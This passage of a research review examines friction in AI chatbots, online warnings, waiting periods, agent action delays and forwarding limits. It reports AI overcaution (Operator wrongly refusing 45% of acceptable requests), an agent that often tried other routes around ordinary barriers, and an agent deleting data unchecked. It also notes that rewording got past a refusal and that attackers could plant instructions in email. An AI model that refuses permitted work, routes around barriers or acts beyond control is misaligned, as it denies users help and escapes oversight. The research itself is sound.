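Fewer requests for an AI's answer mean less reliance, but they don't show that people are relying on it at the right times. A design can also make people remember more of their work while making that work slower and more annoying. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, measured several of these effects together. They had 24 people write eight short paragraphs each: one alone, one with an ordinary chatbot, and six with chatbots that added friction to every exchange. The six chatbots did one of the following:

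- required a prompt of at least 20 words and gave a reply about half as long as the prompt
- asked the person to draft an answer before giving its own
- showed its answer only while the person held down four keys
- hid its answer again after 15 seconds
- answered in one sentence
- replied only with questions

All six made people feel more ownership of their writing, but they also increased the workload and took longer than the ordinary chatbot. On average, each also took longer than writing without AI.

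Later in the same session, people tried to recall what they had written. They scored 38% for the paragraph they wrote with the ordinary chatbot, 88% for the one they wrote alone and 78% for the one where the chatbot only asked questions. Making people draft an answer first was the only design that did not significantly improve recall. Chen and Gero suggest that people contributed an idea but could then adopt the chatbot's finished text without reading it closely. Answering first may therefore protect people against a wrong suggestion without helping them remember what they wrote.

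Remembering a paragraph for part of an hour is also a weak test of learning. Su and colleagues cite stronger evidence from Bastani and colleagues (2025), who found that students with unrestricted access to a chatbot did better while they had it but could do worse once they lost it, and that well-designed safeguards reduced this harm.

Friction does not always make people dissatisfied. Participants using Engage-to-Unlock reported more effort than those using an ordinary chatbot, but they were about as satisfied with their essays and no more frustrated. In Chen and Gero's study, however, all six designs frustrated participants more than the ordinary chatbot did. One participant complained of having to write 100 words to get 50 back. People seem to tolerate extra effort better when it contributes to something they have to produce anyway.

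The right design depends on which of these effects matters most. A tutoring service could reasonably accept slower work if students remember more. A company making a medical decision aid would need to know whether people still accept wrong advice, which Chen and Gero did not test.

### From an hour in the laboratory to months of use

The meal experiment took people about 15 minutes and Su and colleagues' sessions lasted about an hour, but the effects of friction could weaken over months of use. People may habituate, as the students in Vance and colleagues' field experiment did within three weeks. They also find shortcuts, even within a single session. One of Chen and Gero's participants met the 20-word minimum by adding strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in text the chatbot had already written.

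Unlike laboratory participants, who are paid to finish, customers can turn a feature off or use another product. ChatGPT's study mode, introduced in July 2025, helps users work through problems step by step instead of just giving answers, but users choose when to turn it on. If Kocaballi and colleagues are right about who resists friction, the people who most need study mode will be among the least likely to use it.

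The AI also makes errors much more often in these experiments than a good model does in most everyday use, so participants have more reason to stay alert. Someone who has had a hundred good answers in a row may treat a forcing step as a formality.

Over time, people may also get used to a step that annoyed them at first, and those who keep doing part of the work themselves may keep skills that others lose. Testing this would take a trial that randomly assigned people to different designs for several months. It would need to record how many people turned the friction off, how often at the start and end they accepted answers the researchers knew were wrong, and how well they worked without AI afterwards.

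Short experiments are more useful for predicting which designs will fail than which will last. Paid participants who know that researchers are studying them are probably more attentive than ordinary users. If a 20-second delay alone doesn't change how they work, it is unlikely to change how a busy employee works after six months. Answering first and Engage-to-Unlock both changed what people did within an hour, so they have at least passed this easier test.

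## Refusals and warnings that ask a person to reconsider

Cognitive forcing gets people to question an AI's answer. Companies also use refusals and warnings, which can get people to question their own request.

Suppose someone has lost the key to their filing cabinet and asks a chatbot how to open it. The chatbot cannot verify that the cabinet is theirs, and a thief could ask the same question. The chatbot could respond in at least five ways.

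| Response | What the chatbot tells the user | What the user has to think about |
|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | It can't help with that. | Nothing specific, since the user has to guess what was wrong |
| Refusal with reasons | It won't explain how to open the lock because the method would work on other people's cabinets too, but a locksmith could help. | Whether the alternative would do |
| Question about purpose | Is the cabinet yours? | Why they want it open and whether they have the right to open it |
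| Partial safe answer | The manufacturer may be able to supply a new key from the number on the lock. | How to use the information they received |
| Warning the user may pass | Opening someone else's cabinet may be a crime. The instructions appear if the user chooses to continue. | Whether to go ahead |

A refusal is closer to a block than to friction, because waiting will not get the user an answer. But the user can reword the question or ask a different chatbot, so in practice a refusal may only add a step. Its value then depends on what the user does next. Social networks and search engines have run large-scale tests of what people do after seeing a warning.

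### Twitter's prompt before an offensive reply

*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes a six-week randomised experiment that Twitter ran in early 2021 with 219,052 users. When someone clicked to post a reply, software estimated whether the text contained something harmful, such as a threat or a personal attack. If the software flagged the reply, half of the users saw their words again and had to choose whether to post, edit or delete them. The other half posted without interruption.

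Users posted 69% of the prompted replies as written, edited 22% and cancelled 9%. In a sample of 100 edited replies, 37 became less offensive and three became more so. The other 60 stayed about as offensive as before, often because the user had changed nothing of substance or had only put asterisks in a swear word. The prompt stopped or improved about 17% of the replies it interrupted, counting both cancelled replies and those edited to be less offensive.

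Overall, users in the prompted group sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than those in the unprompted group. This effect was smaller than 17% because most offensive replies did not qualify for a prompt. Users in the unprompted group sent an average of 6.2 offensive replies each, of which only about two qualified. Twitter showed prompts only for English replies to another person, and at most twice a day per user.

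The prompt also affected what people wrote later. By the end of the experiment, 12.9% fewer people in the prompted group than in the other group had written a fifth qualifying reply. The total number of replies did not fall significantly, so the prompt does not seem to have discouraged people from joining conversations. Users cancelled 11% of replies at their first prompt but a smaller share at later ones, so Katsaros and colleagues, who all worked for Twitter at the time, recommend changing the wording and design periodically.

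Because Twitter assigned users at random, the experiment measured a causal effect. But it compared the prompt with no interruption, so it can't separate the effect of the pause from the effect of the question.

Other prompts address something besides tone. A read-first prompt suggests opening an article before sharing it, and an accuracy prompt asks people to consider whether a headline is true. Twitter's result is a poor guide to how well these work, because people can often recognise an insult when they reread it but may find a false headline just as convincing the second time.

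### Warnings about child sexual abuse material

Several search engines and pornography sites show a warning to people who appear to be looking for child sexual abuse material. Researchers cannot offer people such material to test whether a warning stops them, so *Effects of automated messages on internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2021) used a legal substitute. The researchers set up a men's fitness website with an advertisement for a fake "barely legal" pornography site. They randomly assigned people who clicked on the advertisement either to go straight to the fake site's entrance or to see a warning first, and recorded who then tried to enter.

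*Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022) used the same method with a fake site that offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024) returned to "barely legal" pornography and included warnings that encouraged people to seek help.

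| Experiment | Participants | Turned back without a warning | Turned back after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 419 | 27% | 38% to 52%, depending on the message |
| 2022 | 528 | 40% | 57% with text, 62% with text and animation |
| 2024 | 474 | About 25% | 53% to 65%, depending on the message |

These experiments provide the best evidence that a warning itself can make people turn back. The wording also seems to matter. In 2021 the most effective messages warned that the pornography might be illegal or that police could trace visitors. Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026) note in *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* that messages about harm had smaller effects that could have been due to chance. All the messages interrupted people, so the interruption alone probably does not explain the results.

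The experiments measured only whether people tried to enter one site, and those who turned back may have gone to another. People determined to find illegal images may also respond differently from people who click on an advertisement for legal ones.

Studies of real searches avoid the second problem but make it harder to isolate the effect of a warning. Pornhub began showing a warning to UK users in 2021 and added a chatbot called reThink in March 2022. The chatbot gave prewritten answers and directed people to an anonymous helpline. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) found that almost 82% of the sessions that triggered a warning triggered only one.

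The evaluators had no data from before Pornhub introduced the warning to compare with that figure, so nobody knows how many of these sessions would have contained only one such search anyway. The same person could also appear in several sessions by changing devices, and some people may have left to search elsewhere.

Scanlan and colleagues also found that the share of searches triggering a warning fell over the two years. It was 0.080% in July 2022, when the chatbot was active, and 0.088% in July 2023, when Pornhub had switched it off. They call this a clear deterrence effect, but the data cannot support such a firm conclusion, because Pornhub had changed the warning's text twice in the two months before it switched off the chatbot, and much else could have changed between one summer and the next. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times and led directly to only 1,656 requests for information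 and 490 visits to the helpline's website.

Google rewrote its own warning in February 2025, which made an effect easier to measure. The old version focused on how to report illegal images, while the new one stressed the consequences of looking for them and offered help. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared nine countries that received the new version with five where Google showed no warning before or after the change. In the nine countries, the share of sessions with a repeat search was 3.8 percentage points lower than expected from the trend in the comparison countries.

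This estimate is causal only if both groups of countries would otherwise have followed the same trend. They had done so in the weeks before the change, which makes the estimate more believable. Umbach and colleagues also compared users of different languages within the same countries, but those groups had not followed the same trend beforehand, so the comparison could not be used as a check. The study measured the benefit of the new wording over the old, so it can't show how many people either version deterred compared with no warning.

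A warning can also succeed by getting people to seek help, even if it does not reduce searches. Ahmia, a search engine for the dark web, blocks searches for abuse material and shows a message with a link to a self-help programme. On seven days, Ó Ciardha and colleagues varied the message at random. People clicked a help link in about 12% of displays of a neutral message, and all eight alternatives did better. The most effective one told people that searching for and viewing the images adds to the harm to children, and it led to clicks in about 20% of displays. Over the whole 70-day campaign, the wording had no detectable effect on how often people searched for the material.

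Some people ignore the messages. *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending*, an interview study of people who had committed such offences, found that most participants had never seen an online warning. Those who had seen one described closing the page or carrying on. These accounts cannot show how often warnings fail, because anyone who stopped after a warning was less likely to be in the study.

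AI companies have started using these warnings too. Nominet's *More than 70 million attempts to access child sexual abuse imagery intercepted* lists OpenAI and two companies known for AI image generation, Stability AI and Civitai, among the companies that have deployed them. Carroll's *More than 70 million warnings sent* (2026) reports that the total of more than 70 million covers two years and many platforms, including ChatGPT, TikTok and Google. This total counts the warnings people received and doesn't show how many of those people stopped looking.

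### From refusals to safe completions

For most other risky requests, AI companies have relied on training their models to refuse. A model trained this way answers in full if it judges a request acceptable and declines if it doesn't. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how this can go wrong in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They asked OpenAI's o3 model two versions of a question about remotely igniting a material used in fireworks. o3 answered in detail when the question sounded like a technical exercise, but refused when it asked for the same information more bluntly. Anyone who received the refusal could have got the answer by rephrasing the question.

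OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with a method it calls safe completions, which concentrates on whether the answer is safe rather than on whether the request sounds malicious. The model learns to choose between three responses:

- It answers harmless questions directly.
- If the details would be risky, it gives general information without them.
- If even a partial answer would be unsafe, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives.

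During training, each answer receives a score from 0 to 1 for safety (*s*) and another for helpfulness (*h*). The model's reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*

With invented scores, a detailed but dangerous answer might have *h* = 1 and *s* = 0.1, for a reward of 0.1. A flat refusal might have *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1, for the same reward. A safe general answer with a useful suggestion might have *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to offer help that is safe to give. Clear reasons and good alternatives also raise the helpfulness score, so a well-explained refusal can receive a higher reward than a flat one.

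To isolate the effect of safe completion, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers compared the models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. The safe-completion model's unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful.

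In a separate automated test, however, the safe-completion model gave unsafe answers to openly malicious requests about illegal activity slightly more often, although Yuan and colleagues think these failures were probably less serious. The test's four-point helpfulness scale also favoured the new method, because a flat refusal got the lowest score and a model could gain a point just by adding general safety advice. The human reviewers did not use this scale, so their preference is better evidence that people found the answers useful.

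OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also credits safe completions with making GPT-5's faster model significantly better than GPT-4o at handling requests about illegal activity. The two models differed in many other ways, so the controlled comparison is more informative. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the refusal but steers the model towards adding an explanation and constructive alternatives.

### Do refusals make people think again?

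In its tests of safe completions, OpenAI rated the answers but did not track what users did next, so the tests cannot show whether someone who receives a refusal reconsiders, rephrases the question or tries another chatbot.

The experiments with warnings are only a rough guide to how people respond to refusals. A Twitter user who saw the prompt had a draft to reread and could change it on the spot. Someone who gets a flat refusal has no draft to revise and may not know what was wrong with the request. If they think the request was reasonable, the obvious next step is to reword it. The two fireworks questions suggest that rewording could get past a refusal-trained model even when the user has not reconsidered the purpose.

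Prichard and colleagues' results suggest that people take notice when a message mentions a consequence they care about, such as breaking the law. A chatbot's explanation of a refusal or warning might have a similar effect if it describes the danger, but probably not if it only cites a company policy.

Of the five responses, a question about purpose may be the most likely to prompt reflection, because the user has to put a reason into words. It could help someone who is acting on impulse or has overlooked a risk to other people. It offers little protection against deliberate misuse, since the chatbot can't check the answer. Under the policy that Yuan and colleagues describe, the chatbot refuses a user who states a clear intention to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed, so a malicious user has good reason to lie. Limits on accounts and volume are better suited to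 stopping someone who keeps trying, because they don't depend on persuasion.

To test directly whether refusals and warnings make people reconsider, researchers could randomly give users who make similar borderline requests a flat refusal, an explanation or a question, then record their next few messages. They would also need to ask those users later whether they had found the information elsewhere. Otherwise, a company could mistake a user who left for one who changed their mind.

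### The cost of refusing too much

A model can be very safe and still refuse many harmless requests. At its launch, OpenAI's Operator agent wrongly refused 45% of the acceptable requests in a test of needless refusals, compared with 10% for GPT-4o. OpenAI had deliberately made the first release especially cautious.

Operator and GPT-4o both scored 100% on the harmful requests in the same test, so Operator's extra caution did not improve its score there. It may have helped with a harder set of harmful requests, where Operator scored 92% and GPT-4o scored 80%.

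The downside of such caution grows with the share of risky-sounding requests that come from people who mean no harm. Suppose 100 people make such requests and five have bad intentions. If both models refuse all five, GPT-4o would also refuse about 10 of the 95 innocent users, and Operator about 43, at the rates measured in the test. Companies choose test requests to be difficult, so neither model would refuse nearly as large a share of everyday requests.

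Operator's result is now nearly two years old, and OpenAI's models have since gained safe completions as an alternative to refusing. Yuan and colleagues tested their two matched models on 620 prompts related to biological risks, including some that only appeared dangerous. The safe-completion model was as safe as the refusal-trained one and scored about half a point higher on the four-point helpfulness scale. This suggests that a model can be more useful in a sensitive field without becoming less safe. These scores don't show the share of harmless requests refused, so they aren't directly comparable with Operator's 55%.

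A mistaken warning does less harm than a mistaken refusal because the user can bypass it. Before Twitter's experiment, reviewers judged that 5% of the replies its software would have flagged were inoffensive. People who wrote such replies could still post them with one more click. A chatbot that wrongly refused 5% of requests would leave those users without an answer, so a company needs much better evidence of danger to justify a refusal than to justify a warning.

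### Paternalism and the user's choice

Critics can reasonably object that a company has no right to decide which choices adults should reconsider. The usual defence is that a warning users can bypass leaves the choice with them. This is convincing when the user is the one at risk. For example, someone planning a solo winter hike can read an avalanche warning and still get the route.

However, the choice is not entirely free, because a warning may turn away people who had good reasons to continue, just as the mail-in form kept people from collecting their money. A warning can also feel like an accusation. Some people who contacted the helpline after seeing a warning about abuse material were panicking about the police, and one user told Pornhub's chatbot that they had searched for "child" by accident.

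The defence is much weaker when the harm would fall on someone else. Twitter users posted most of the flagged replies unchanged, and the recipients had no say. Letting users proceed may be acceptable for the sake of free speech, but not when they are searching for images of child abuse. Google filters its results and Ahmia blocks the search whatever the user decides, and the warning is meant to influence what the user does next.

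A partial answer gives the user something useful, so it can seem less paternalistic than a refusal. But it may restrict the user more if they don't realise that the chatbot has left anything out. GPT-5 avoided this problem in its answer to the fireworks question by stating which details it would not provide. It also suggested using the manufacturer's data and working under a licensed technician. A user who knows what is missing can disagree with the decision or ask someone qualified.

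## Waiting periods before an action takes effect

People can pass most warnings with one more click, so someone who is angry or in a hurry may continue without reconsidering. A waiting period prevents them from continuing for an hour, a day or a week. In US states with handgun waiting laws, for example, buyers receive the gun only after the wait ends. Other cooling-off periods let people cancel an action that has already taken effect. A US homeowner who signs a contract for a new roof is often bound by it at once but has three days to cancel.

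### What can change during a wait

The simplest reason to wait is that an impulse fades. Suppose its strength halves every six hours. If it starts at *s*₀, its strength after *t* hours is

*s*(*t*) = *s*₀ × (1/2)^(*t*/6)

In a simple model with an invented rate, half of an impulse remains after six hours, a quarter after twelve hours and a sixteenth after a day. Real impulses fade less smoothly, and another argument or advertisement can bring one back to full strength.

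Still, in the model, a longer wait may add little because the first day removes about 94% of the impulse. A second day can remove at most the remaining 6%, but it delays everyone just as much. The right length also depends on how quickly the impulse fades. If its strength halved every three days instead, almost 80% would remain after one day.

New information can also arrive during a wait. A buyer may find a lower price elsewhere, or a company may learn that an invoice was fake. Finally, a wait gives other people time to step in. *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* notes that gun waiting periods let police check whether a buyer is purchasing a gun for someone barred from owning one. An impulse can fade without anyone's help, but new information is useful only if it arrives before the wait ends, and other people can step in only if they know about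 the action.

### Handgun waits and deaths

In *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017) studied US laws that make people wait, typically two to seven days, between buying a handgun and receiving it. Using every change in these laws from 1970 to 2014, they compared trends in gun deaths in states that adopted a wait with trends in other states. They estimated that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by 17%, or about 36 a year in an average state. Homicides by other means did not change significantly, so people without a gun do not seem to have turned to other weapons.

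However, states that choose to adopt a waiting period may also be changing in other ways that reduce violence. Luca and colleagues therefore looked separately at the Brady Act, a federal law that forced 19 states to introduce a five-day wait between 1994 and 1998. They again estimated a 17% fall in gun homicides. The Act also required background checks, so they had to separate the two effects statistically.

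Their results for suicide were less stable. Gun suicides fell by 7% to 11% in the main analysis, but this effect did not hold up when the researchers allowed for a different trend in each state. Some versions of the analysis also suggested that suicides by other methods rose.

Later work found weaker effects. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* estimated the effects of gun laws from the fifth year after a state introduced them. It estimated that waiting periods led to 1% fewer gun homicides, 2% fewer gun suicides and, in a separate calculation, 5% fewer gun deaths overall, but all three results could be due to chance. The plausible range for homicides ran from 13% fewer to 14% more, which excludes the 17% reduction that Luca and colleagues found.

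Other researchers are more confident about the effect on suicide than on homicide. *Imperfect Synthetic Controls* cites a literature review that found "moderate evidence" that waiting periods reduce gun suicides, while *Trends and Disparities* describes the evidence on homicides as limited. Gun waiting periods probably prevent some deaths, but 17% looks like an optimistic estimate.

None of these studies can isolate the effect of an impulse fading, because the same laws also give police more time. A 2016 study by Koenig and Schindler provides some indirect support for the role of impulse. It found that after the Sandy Hook school shooting, gun purchases rose less in states with waiting periods than in other states. This fits the idea that a wait deters impulsive buyers, although the two groups of states may also differ in other ways.

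### Why people need to know what they are deciding

Experiments can separate the effect of a wait from the effect of a law. In *Waiting to Choose*, Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2016) recruited 122 online workers and let them choose how many tasks to do in each of two one-hour work periods. Putting tasks off until the second period was tempting, but it usually meant doing more of them in total.

Some workers chose how to divide tasks between periods as soon as they learned about the choice, while others waited an hour before choosing. Those who waited assigned 17% more tasks to the first period. They put every task in the first period in 73% of their choices, compared with 46% for those who chose immediately.

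Another group also waited an hour, but learned about the choice only when the hour was over. Their choices differed from those of workers who didn't wait by about 3%, which could easily be due to chance. An hour's delay therefore had no detectable effect unless people knew about the choice while they waited.

Imas and colleagues repeated the experiment in a laboratory, where participants could not ask anyone for advice, and the wait raised the number of tasks in the first period by 14%. Right after choosing, participants answered questions that had a tempting wrong answer. Those who had waited did no better, which suggests that the wait made them think harder about that choice but did not make them more careful in general.

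The researchers also tested a one-day wait at a grocery shop in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Customers received a coupon for a bag of flour, and its value rose by one bag for each day they saved it, up to five bags. When customers could use the coupon the day they received it, 25% redeemed it at the first opportunity, for a single bag. When they had to wait until the next day, and the increases also started a day later, 9% did. Imas and colleagues could not rule out other explanations as firmly in the shop as in the laboratory.

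People made these small decisions calmly, so the experiments are weak evidence about decisions made in anger or despair. Designers can still take a practical rule from them, which is to show people the exact decision before the wait begins. If an AI service locks a risky feature for a day and explains the risk only afterward, its users may wait out the day without thinking about the risk.

### Why people rarely use a right to cancel

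US law has given consumers three days to cancel certain contracts since the late 1960s, mainly to protect them from high-pressure selling. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) describes a telephone survey of businesses covered by these rules, mostly home improvement contractors and some gyms. Of the 155 that gave customers written notice of the right, 35% said nobody ever cancelled within the three days. Nearly three-quarters said 2% or fewer of their customers cancelled.

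These are sellers' own estimates, and only about one in nine of the businesses the researchers called agreed to answer questions. But earlier evidence from buyers was similar. In a 1981 survey of more than 1,400 consumers, sponsored by the Federal Trade Commission, none reported using the right to cancel a door-to-door sale. Most of the buyers had little reason to cancel, since 78% were very satisfied.

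The three days also ended before about 82% of the buyers received their goods, so the most useful new information arrived too late. Most of the dissatisfied customers who took no action said they weren't that dissatisfied, while others thought that acting would do no good or did not want to offend the salesperson.

A right to cancel may do some good even if few people use it. In Marketplace's *cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), Sovern suggested that businesses might be offering better deals so that customers would not want to cancel. In the earlier article, however, Sovern judged that cancellations were probably too rare to deter bad selling. Still, more than four-fifths of the businesses that answered a question about the right's cost said it had cost them little or nothing.

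Buyers seem more likely to cancel when sellers tell them aloud that they have the right to. Among sellers who only gave written notice, 53% said that buyers never cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also mentioned the right aloud. One seller admitted avoiding the subject because it might lead a customer to cancel. The two groups of sellers may differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that an AI product with a cancellation window should point it out to users instead of leaving it in the terms of service.

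A compulsory wait and an optional right perform differently mainly because they lead to different outcomes when the person does nothing. Products can also combine the two by delaying an action and then carrying it out automatically.

| Design | If the person does nothing | Who has to make an effort |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, then confirm | The action never happens | Anyone who still wants it |
| Wait, then automatic action | The action happens late | Anyone who has changed their mind |
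| Immediate action with a right to cancel | The action stands | Anyone who has changed their mind |

In a hypothetical example, 100 people order something on impulse, and by the next day 20 of them no longer want it. One person in four never takes a follow-up step, however easy. With a right to cancel, 5 of the 20 keep something they don't want, and the other 80 people are unaffected. If everyone has to wait a day and then confirm, none of the 20 gets something they don't want, but 20 of the other 80 miss out on something they did want.

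Ignoring the drawbacks of the delay itself, confirmation is better in this example only if an unwanted purchase does more than four times as much harm as a missed one. That is plausible for a gun or a large investment but not for a pair of shoes. Real cancellation rights probably protect fewer people than the example assumes, because people also tend to stick with a choice they have made.

Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* describes similar findings from Deakin University in Australia. Customers with a cooling-off right did not change their minds, even when they considered the alternative better. About 30% responded only when the seller contacted them and asked whether they still wanted to opt in. Asking people at the end of the wait whether they still want to go ahead may therefore be more effective than relying on them to remember a cooling-off right.

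### Waits on crypto purchases and bank payments

In October 2023 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) began applying stricter rules to cryptoasset promotions, though firms that asked for an extension had until January 2024. One rule requires a 24-hour wait for anyone investing with a firm for the first time. An FCA director said many people regret "making a hasty decision" about crypto, according to Blockworks' *UK Regulator’s New Crypto Rules Include ‘Cooling-off Period’ for Investors*.

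When a customer asks to see a direct offer, the firm must wait at least 24 hours before showing it. The firm must then ask whether the customer wants to continue or leave, and give both options equal prominence. Because the customer has to confirm after the wait, someone who loses interest and never comes back buys nothing.

The design may fall short of what Imas and colleagues' experiments support, because customers see the offer only at the end of the wait. They can still spend the day thinking about crypto in general if the firm gives them something to consider. The FCA's *Assessing firms’ compliance with ‘back end’ cryptoasset financial promotions rules* (2024) reports that several firms in its sample described their products and the risks at the start, explained the reason for the wait and displayed the time remaining.

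Every firm in the sample imposed the 24-hour wait, but some undermined it. Several did not clearly offer customers the choice to leave when the wait ended, or made that option less prominent. Some let customers deposit money during the wait without explaining that withdrawing it would incur a fee. Such a fee turns helpful friction into sludge because customers who change their minds must pay to get their money back.

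The FCA also warned that customers could become confused or frustrated if firms did not explain the wait, or did not mention it until customers were well into the sign-up process. The review checked whether firms followed the rules, so it did not measure whether the wait changed how many people invested or how many regretted it. Researchers could measure this by randomly assigning customers to different waits and asking them about their decisions some months later.

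Banks delay payments mainly to give someone time to step in. Since October 2024, a UK bank with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud against a customer has been able to hold the payment for up to 72 hours longer than the usual limit. The bank can use that time to contact the customer or the police, since the delay alone may not help if a fraudster keeps pressuring the customer by phone. If the payment is genuine, the bank must cover any interest or late fees the delay caused, but money can't always make up for a missed deadline. Most customers avoid the wait because the power applies only to suspicious payments.

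Since 2022, banks in Singapore have had to wait at least 12 hours before activating a new digital security token, which customers use on their phones to approve payments. If someone steals a customer's login details and sets up a token on the thief's phone, the delay gives the customer a chance to see a notification and call the bank. Customers who have just replaced a broken phone face the same wait.

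### Delaying an agent's actions

AI agents make it easier for people to act on impulse. Someone who wants to resign at midnight after a bad day would normally have to write the letter and find the right address, and might reconsider while doing so. An agent can do both within seconds. If the agent's software held the resignation until morning and then asked whether to send it, the user would regain some time to reconsider.

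A wait does nothing about the agent's own mistakes unless someone or something reviews the action in the meantime. If a reviewer looks at a harmful action before the wait ends with probability *v*, and blocks a share *d* of the harmful actions they look at, the wait stops

*v* × *d*

of the harmful actions. Suppose an agent holds every outgoing email for ten minutes. If its user looks at a fifth of the harmful ones in time and catches half of those, the wait stops 10% of them. Extending it to eight hours might raise *v* to 80% and the share stopped to 40%. But if the user is no more attentive than Anthropic's professional testers, who blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands, no wait will stop more than 13.6%.

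Unlike an approval request, a timed wait need not interrupt anyone. The user can look through a list of pending emails when convenient, though a long list may encourage skimming. Software can also delay every email, so the protection doesn't depend on the agent recognising which ones are risky. If an automated check reviews the emails, it may need only a few seconds, so the wait can be too short for most users to notice.

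Gmail already delays each message by 5 to 30 seconds so that the sender can cancel it. That is long enough for someone who notices a missing attachment just after clicking "send", but not for a user who is away from the screen while an agent works. A delay of a few minutes on deletions would have given Summer Yue time to reach the computer and stop OpenClaw.

Developers also have to decide what happens when the wait ends. If the agent then acts automatically, a user who never checks has no protection, as with consumers' cancellation rights. If the action expires instead, an inattentive user may miss a deadline. Expiry makes more sense for an unusual payment to a new recipient, and automatic sending for a routine reply about a meeting. Always-on agents make the choice more important, because they can act at night. A one-hour wait that begins at 3 a.m. protects few users, and an attacker who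 plants instructions in an email could choose that time.

Waiting periods can also apply to AI development. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes a November 2026 proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help improve its successors. Anthropic itself, however, adopted a 14-day wait.

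Waiting periods work poorly when timing matters, such as when buying the last seat on a flight. They can also cause new errors when later steps depend on the delayed one. An agent might book a non-refundable hotel as if a pending flight purchase had gone through, and the user might then cancel the flight. An agent may also treat the delay as a failure and try another route, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did when it met ordinary barriers in OpenAI's tests. This could leave the user with two copies of the same order. The software should show the agent that the action is pending and when the wait will end, and should hold back any later step that depends on the action.

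## Limits on volume and identity checks for sensitive uses

A volume cap limits how much one account can do in a given time, whereas a waiting period delays an action but doesn't restrict how often someone can repeat it. An identity check makes people prove who they are before they can act at all. Both caps and identity checks work by making harm harder to carry out, not by getting people to reconsider.

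### Why caps fall hardest on mass misuse

Suppose a fraudster wants to send *N* messages a day and each account can send at most *k*. The number of accounts the fraudster needs is

*N* / *k*

In a hypothetical example, a fraudster who wants to send 100,000 messages a day under a daily cap of 100 per account needs 1,000 accounts. If anyone can open an account for ten cents with a throwaway email address, the accounts cost $100 and the cap barely matters. If each account also requires a different stolen ID that costs $20, the total rises to about $20,000, or 20 cents per message on the first day. A scam that earns an average of five cents per message would lose money that day. If the company bans the accounts within a day, the fraudster has to buy another thousand the next day.

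Someone who wants to send a single threatening message needs only one account, with or without the volume cap. An identity check may still deter them because the police could trace the account, but it adds almost no expense if they use their own ID.

When accounts are easy to create, users can evade a volume cap by opening more of them. An identity check alone doesn't limit how much a verified account can send. Companies therefore have good reason to use both. This also helps honest heavy users, because a shop that sends 100,000 delivery notices a day can verify its identity and ask for a higher limit.

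### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

The first version of WhatsApp let users forward a message to 256 chats at once, and a later limit was 20. In 2019, after false rumours had spread widely during elections in Brazil and India, WhatsApp cut the limit to five. In April 2020, during the coronavirus pandemic, it limited the forwarding of "highly forwarded" messages to one chat at a time. This was meant to slow viral messages so that accurate information could catch up, according to MIT Technology Review's *WhatsApp is limiting message forwarding to combat coronavirus misinformation* (2020).

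WhatsApp said forwarding fell by 25% worldwide after it introduced the limit of five. Two weeks after the 2020 change, it reported a 70% fall in the number of highly forwarded messages (The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020)). These are large effects for such a small obstacle, but they measure forwarding, not false content. Gadgets 360's *WhatsApp claims 70 percent reduction in highly frequently forwarded messages* points out that people can still copy a message's text and paste it into as many chats as they like. If some users did that instead of forwarding, the spread of viral messages fell by less than 70%.

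De Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) tested whether limits on forwarding can stop a false story or only slow it. In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, they simulated the story's spread like that of a disease. They collected data from 6,470 public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia and linked groups that had members in common. In the simulation, one person shares a message with a limited number of groups. Everyone in those groups sees it, and some of them share it in turn.

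Lower limits slowed the message's spread. With a limit of five, it took about ten times as long as with a limit of 256, and in some cases up to a hundred times as long. But a message that people were eager to share still reached the whole network.

A rough calculation helps explain why. WhatsApp groups could have up to 256 members at the time, so a person who forwarded a message to five full groups could reach about 1,280 people. The message keeps spreading if, on average, more than one of them does the same, so a limit of five groups can stop it only if fewer than about one person in 1,280 passes it on. With a limit of one group, the threshold is one in 256. Most groups are smaller and many share members, so in practice these limits could stop messages that a larger share of people pass on, but limiting the number of chats only weakly limits how many people a message reaches.

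Slowing a message can still be worthwhile because most messages don't last long. About 80% of the images that de Freitas Melo and colleagues tracked disappeared within two days, so a delay may keep some from spreading far before people lose interest. Delays may not help much against the fastest messages. When the researchers used the real timing of posts in India, a message reached 60% of users within 200 minutes, even with a forwarding limit of five. Part of that speed came from what looked like automated posting. In Indonesia, it took more than two weeks for over 80% of users to share the message.

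The simulation covered only public groups and predates the 2020 limit of one chat. It may also make the limits look stronger than they are. In the model, nobody can ever share a message with more than five groups. The real limit applies to each forward, so a determined user can forward the same message again.

### Two-factor checks on European card payments

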